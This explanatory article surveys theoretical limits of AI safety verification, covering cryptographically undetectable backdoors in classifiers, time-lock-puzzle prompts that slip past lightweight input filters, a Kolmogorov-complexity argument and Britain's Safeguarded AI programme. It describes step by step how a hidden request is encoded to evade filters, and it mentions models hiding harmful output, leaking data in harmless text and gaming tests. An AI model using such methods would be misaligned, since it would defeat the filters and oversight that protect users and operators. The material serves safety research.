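### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some theorems show that people can't always find a hidden danger by inspecting a finished model. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will detect.

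Their simplest construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key. The altered classifier checks certain parts of each input for a valid signature. If it finds one, it changes its answer. Otherwise, it behaves exactly like the original. A tester who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to see any difference.

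Anyone who read the classifier's code would notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore also hid a backdoor in the weights of a simple type of network whose first layer is random. The attacker draws those weights from a distribution that looks like an ordinary bell curve but has a regular pattern along one secret direction. Even someone with the weights and training data would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve to find the pattern. The attacker, who knows the direction, can change the network's answer by slightly altering an input.

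This result limits verification as well as testing. A sound verifier would never certify the altered network as robust, because that network has adversarial examples. If a fast, sound verifier could certify honestly trained networks of the same type, people could detect the backdoor by checking whether a network was certified, which contradicts the theorem. A fast, sound verifier must therefore fail to certify the honestly trained networks too.

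The theorem doesn't rule out slow verification or networks designed to be easy to verify. This attack works because the trainer chooses the random weights dishonestly, so a customer could prevent it during training by supplying the random numbers and requiring a cryptographic proof that the trainer used them correctly.

In 2024, Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer and colleagues showed that it is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Suppose the correct answer for x is 7x, and numbers wrap around after 100, so that 101 becomes 0. A backdoored model gives the correct answer for every number except 30. To get a safe answer for 30, a user picks a random number r from 0 to 100, asks the model about 30 + r and r, and subtracts:

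7(30 + r) − 7r = 7 × 30.

The result is 210, which wraps around to 8. It can be wrong only if one of the two questions is 30, which happens for 2 of the 101 possible values of r. Repeating the process and taking the most common answer makes an error even less likely.

The method works because the correct answers follow a simple rule, even if the model doesn't. Goldwasser and colleagues extended it to other functions with a known mathematical structure, including polynomials. Nobody has found a comparable structure for recognizing pigs or writing text.

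### Prompts that no cheap filter can recognize

Many companies put a small filter in front of a large model to block dangerous requests. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some models, a filter cannot do this reliably if it is much faster than the model.

Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a long time to solve. The creator multiplies two secret prime numbers to get n, chooses a number r, and asks for

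r^(2ᵗ) mod n,

which is the remainder after squaring r a total of t times and dividing by n. Anyone who doesn't know the primes apparently has to do the squarings one after another, and extra computers don't help.

With n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, squaring r ten times and keeping only the remainder after dividing by n each time gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can instead divide 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by (7 − 1)(11 − 1) = 60, which leaves a remainder of 4, and compute 2⁴ = 16. Real puzzles use primes with hundreds of digits and far more squarings.

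An attacker can use such a puzzle to hide a request:

1. The attacker creates a puzzle and encrypts a dangerous request, with the solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits.
2. A small language model writes an innocent-looking prompt. It normally chooses each word partly at random, but the attacker uses the bits from the first step to make those choices.
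3. The large model works out the bits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

A filter that can't run long enough to solve the puzzle can't distinguish this prompt from an ordinary one. The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure, that there are many possible innocent prompts, and that the filter is much faster than the model and can't use the model's weights.

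The theorem also assumes that someone built the model to decode these prompts, a behaviour that Ball and colleagues acknowledge is contrived. It therefore doesn't show that today's chatbots can decode such prompts. It rules out a universal outside filter for untrusted models, but not verification by people who have the weights and enough computing power.

Filtering a model's answers can be just as difficult. Ball and colleagues describe a model that hides harmful content in its answers behind a much longer puzzle, so even a filter with more computing power than the model can't recognize the content. This case is even more artificial, because they assume the surrounding world somehow responds to the hidden content.

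Ball and colleagues conclude that judgment can't be separated from intelligence, so safety has to be part of the model. But some safeguards outside the model don't depend on recognizing dangerous text. Even if a model decodes a secret instruction to email a file to a stranger, an agent design such as CaMeL can block the email. Their theorem would matter more if the attacker could receive permitted messages, because the model might hide stolen data in harmless-looking text.

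### The argument from incompleteness

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims that AI safety verification has a limit that no amount of computing power can overcome. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A list of a million coin toss results almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the list is likely to print it.

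Hasan combines an AI system's input, its output and a policy into one string x. Let P(x) mean that the output complies with the policy. The theorem states that for any sound formal system there is a limit beyond which it can't prove any statement of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the formal system could prove such a statement for n = 1,000,000. A program could then go through all possible proofs, stop at the first one that proves such a statement, and print the x in it. The program would need a fixed set of instructions, perhaps 10,000 bits long, plus about 20 bits to store n. These roughly 10,020 bits would be enough to print x, which contradicts the statement that no program of a million bits or fewer can do so.

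The theorem is correct, but it doesn't support Hasan's broader conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case above some level of complexity. The contradiction in its proof comes only from the claim that x is complex, and Gregory Chaitin proved in 1974 that formal systems can't prove such claims beyond a certain limit. Compliance alone may be easy to prove. Suppose the policy requires a motor's speed setting to stay at or below 10, and the system outputs 7. Comparing the two numbers verifies compliance, even if the input is a very complex photograph.

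Older results in logic rule out a universal verifier, one that could decide for every possible program whether that program will ever perform a forbidden action. But builders don't have to verify every possible program, and can reject any design they can't prove safe. Hasan similarly recommends that each output come with its own proof.

### What researchers are building now

Few researchers propose relying on proof alone. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which an international group of researchers published in 2025, recommends several layers of defence. It divides research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. Verification belongs mainly to the second. Dalrymple and colleagues also call for a portfolio of methods, as does Hatfield-Dodds, but they disagree about how much proofs can contribute.

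The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted had a fairly narrow goal for formal verification. They wanted mechanisms that provably prevent specific dangerous actions, such as an AI system sending data out without permission. The recommendation matches the business interests of one author, who co-founded a company that makes oversight tools for AI agents. The study discloses this, and the experts' answers determined its ranking.

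The clearest change has come in Britain, where the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funding body, is spending £59 million on a programme called Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple led it for almost three years, and Ammann leads it now. The original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical safety guarantees, and to build support for releasing powerful AI only behind a verified gatekeeper.

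ARIA has since abandoned much of that plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected, so there was less need to train specialised ones to write proofs. The agency moved £18 million from that work to tools for modelling and verification. It also cancelled a planned round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity the main focus. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, events had disproved the assumption that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely to come in time.

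The programme, which ends in late 2027, now aims to help large groups of AI agents write verified software. Dalrymple suggested starting with a formally verified firewall for connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. A firewall is a good candidate because its rules are precise and its inputs are digital, so engineers need only a limited model of the physical world. Even Dickson, who doubts that proofs can prevent the most serious AI threats, supports more work on verifying the software behind such infrastructure.

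The tools could also help train AI. A model that learns to write code by passing tests may find ways to pass them without solving the problem. Dalrymple points out that this is much harder when the model has to prove that its code is correct in every case.

As AI writes more code and proofs, people will have to focus on specifications and assumptions. Ammann therefore wants tools that help them find hidden assumptions and unusual cases. In its 2026 call for cybersecurity proposals, ARIA offered to fund some teams to build and verify critical components and others to attack them, because an attack can reveal a mistaken assumption that a proof checker would accept.
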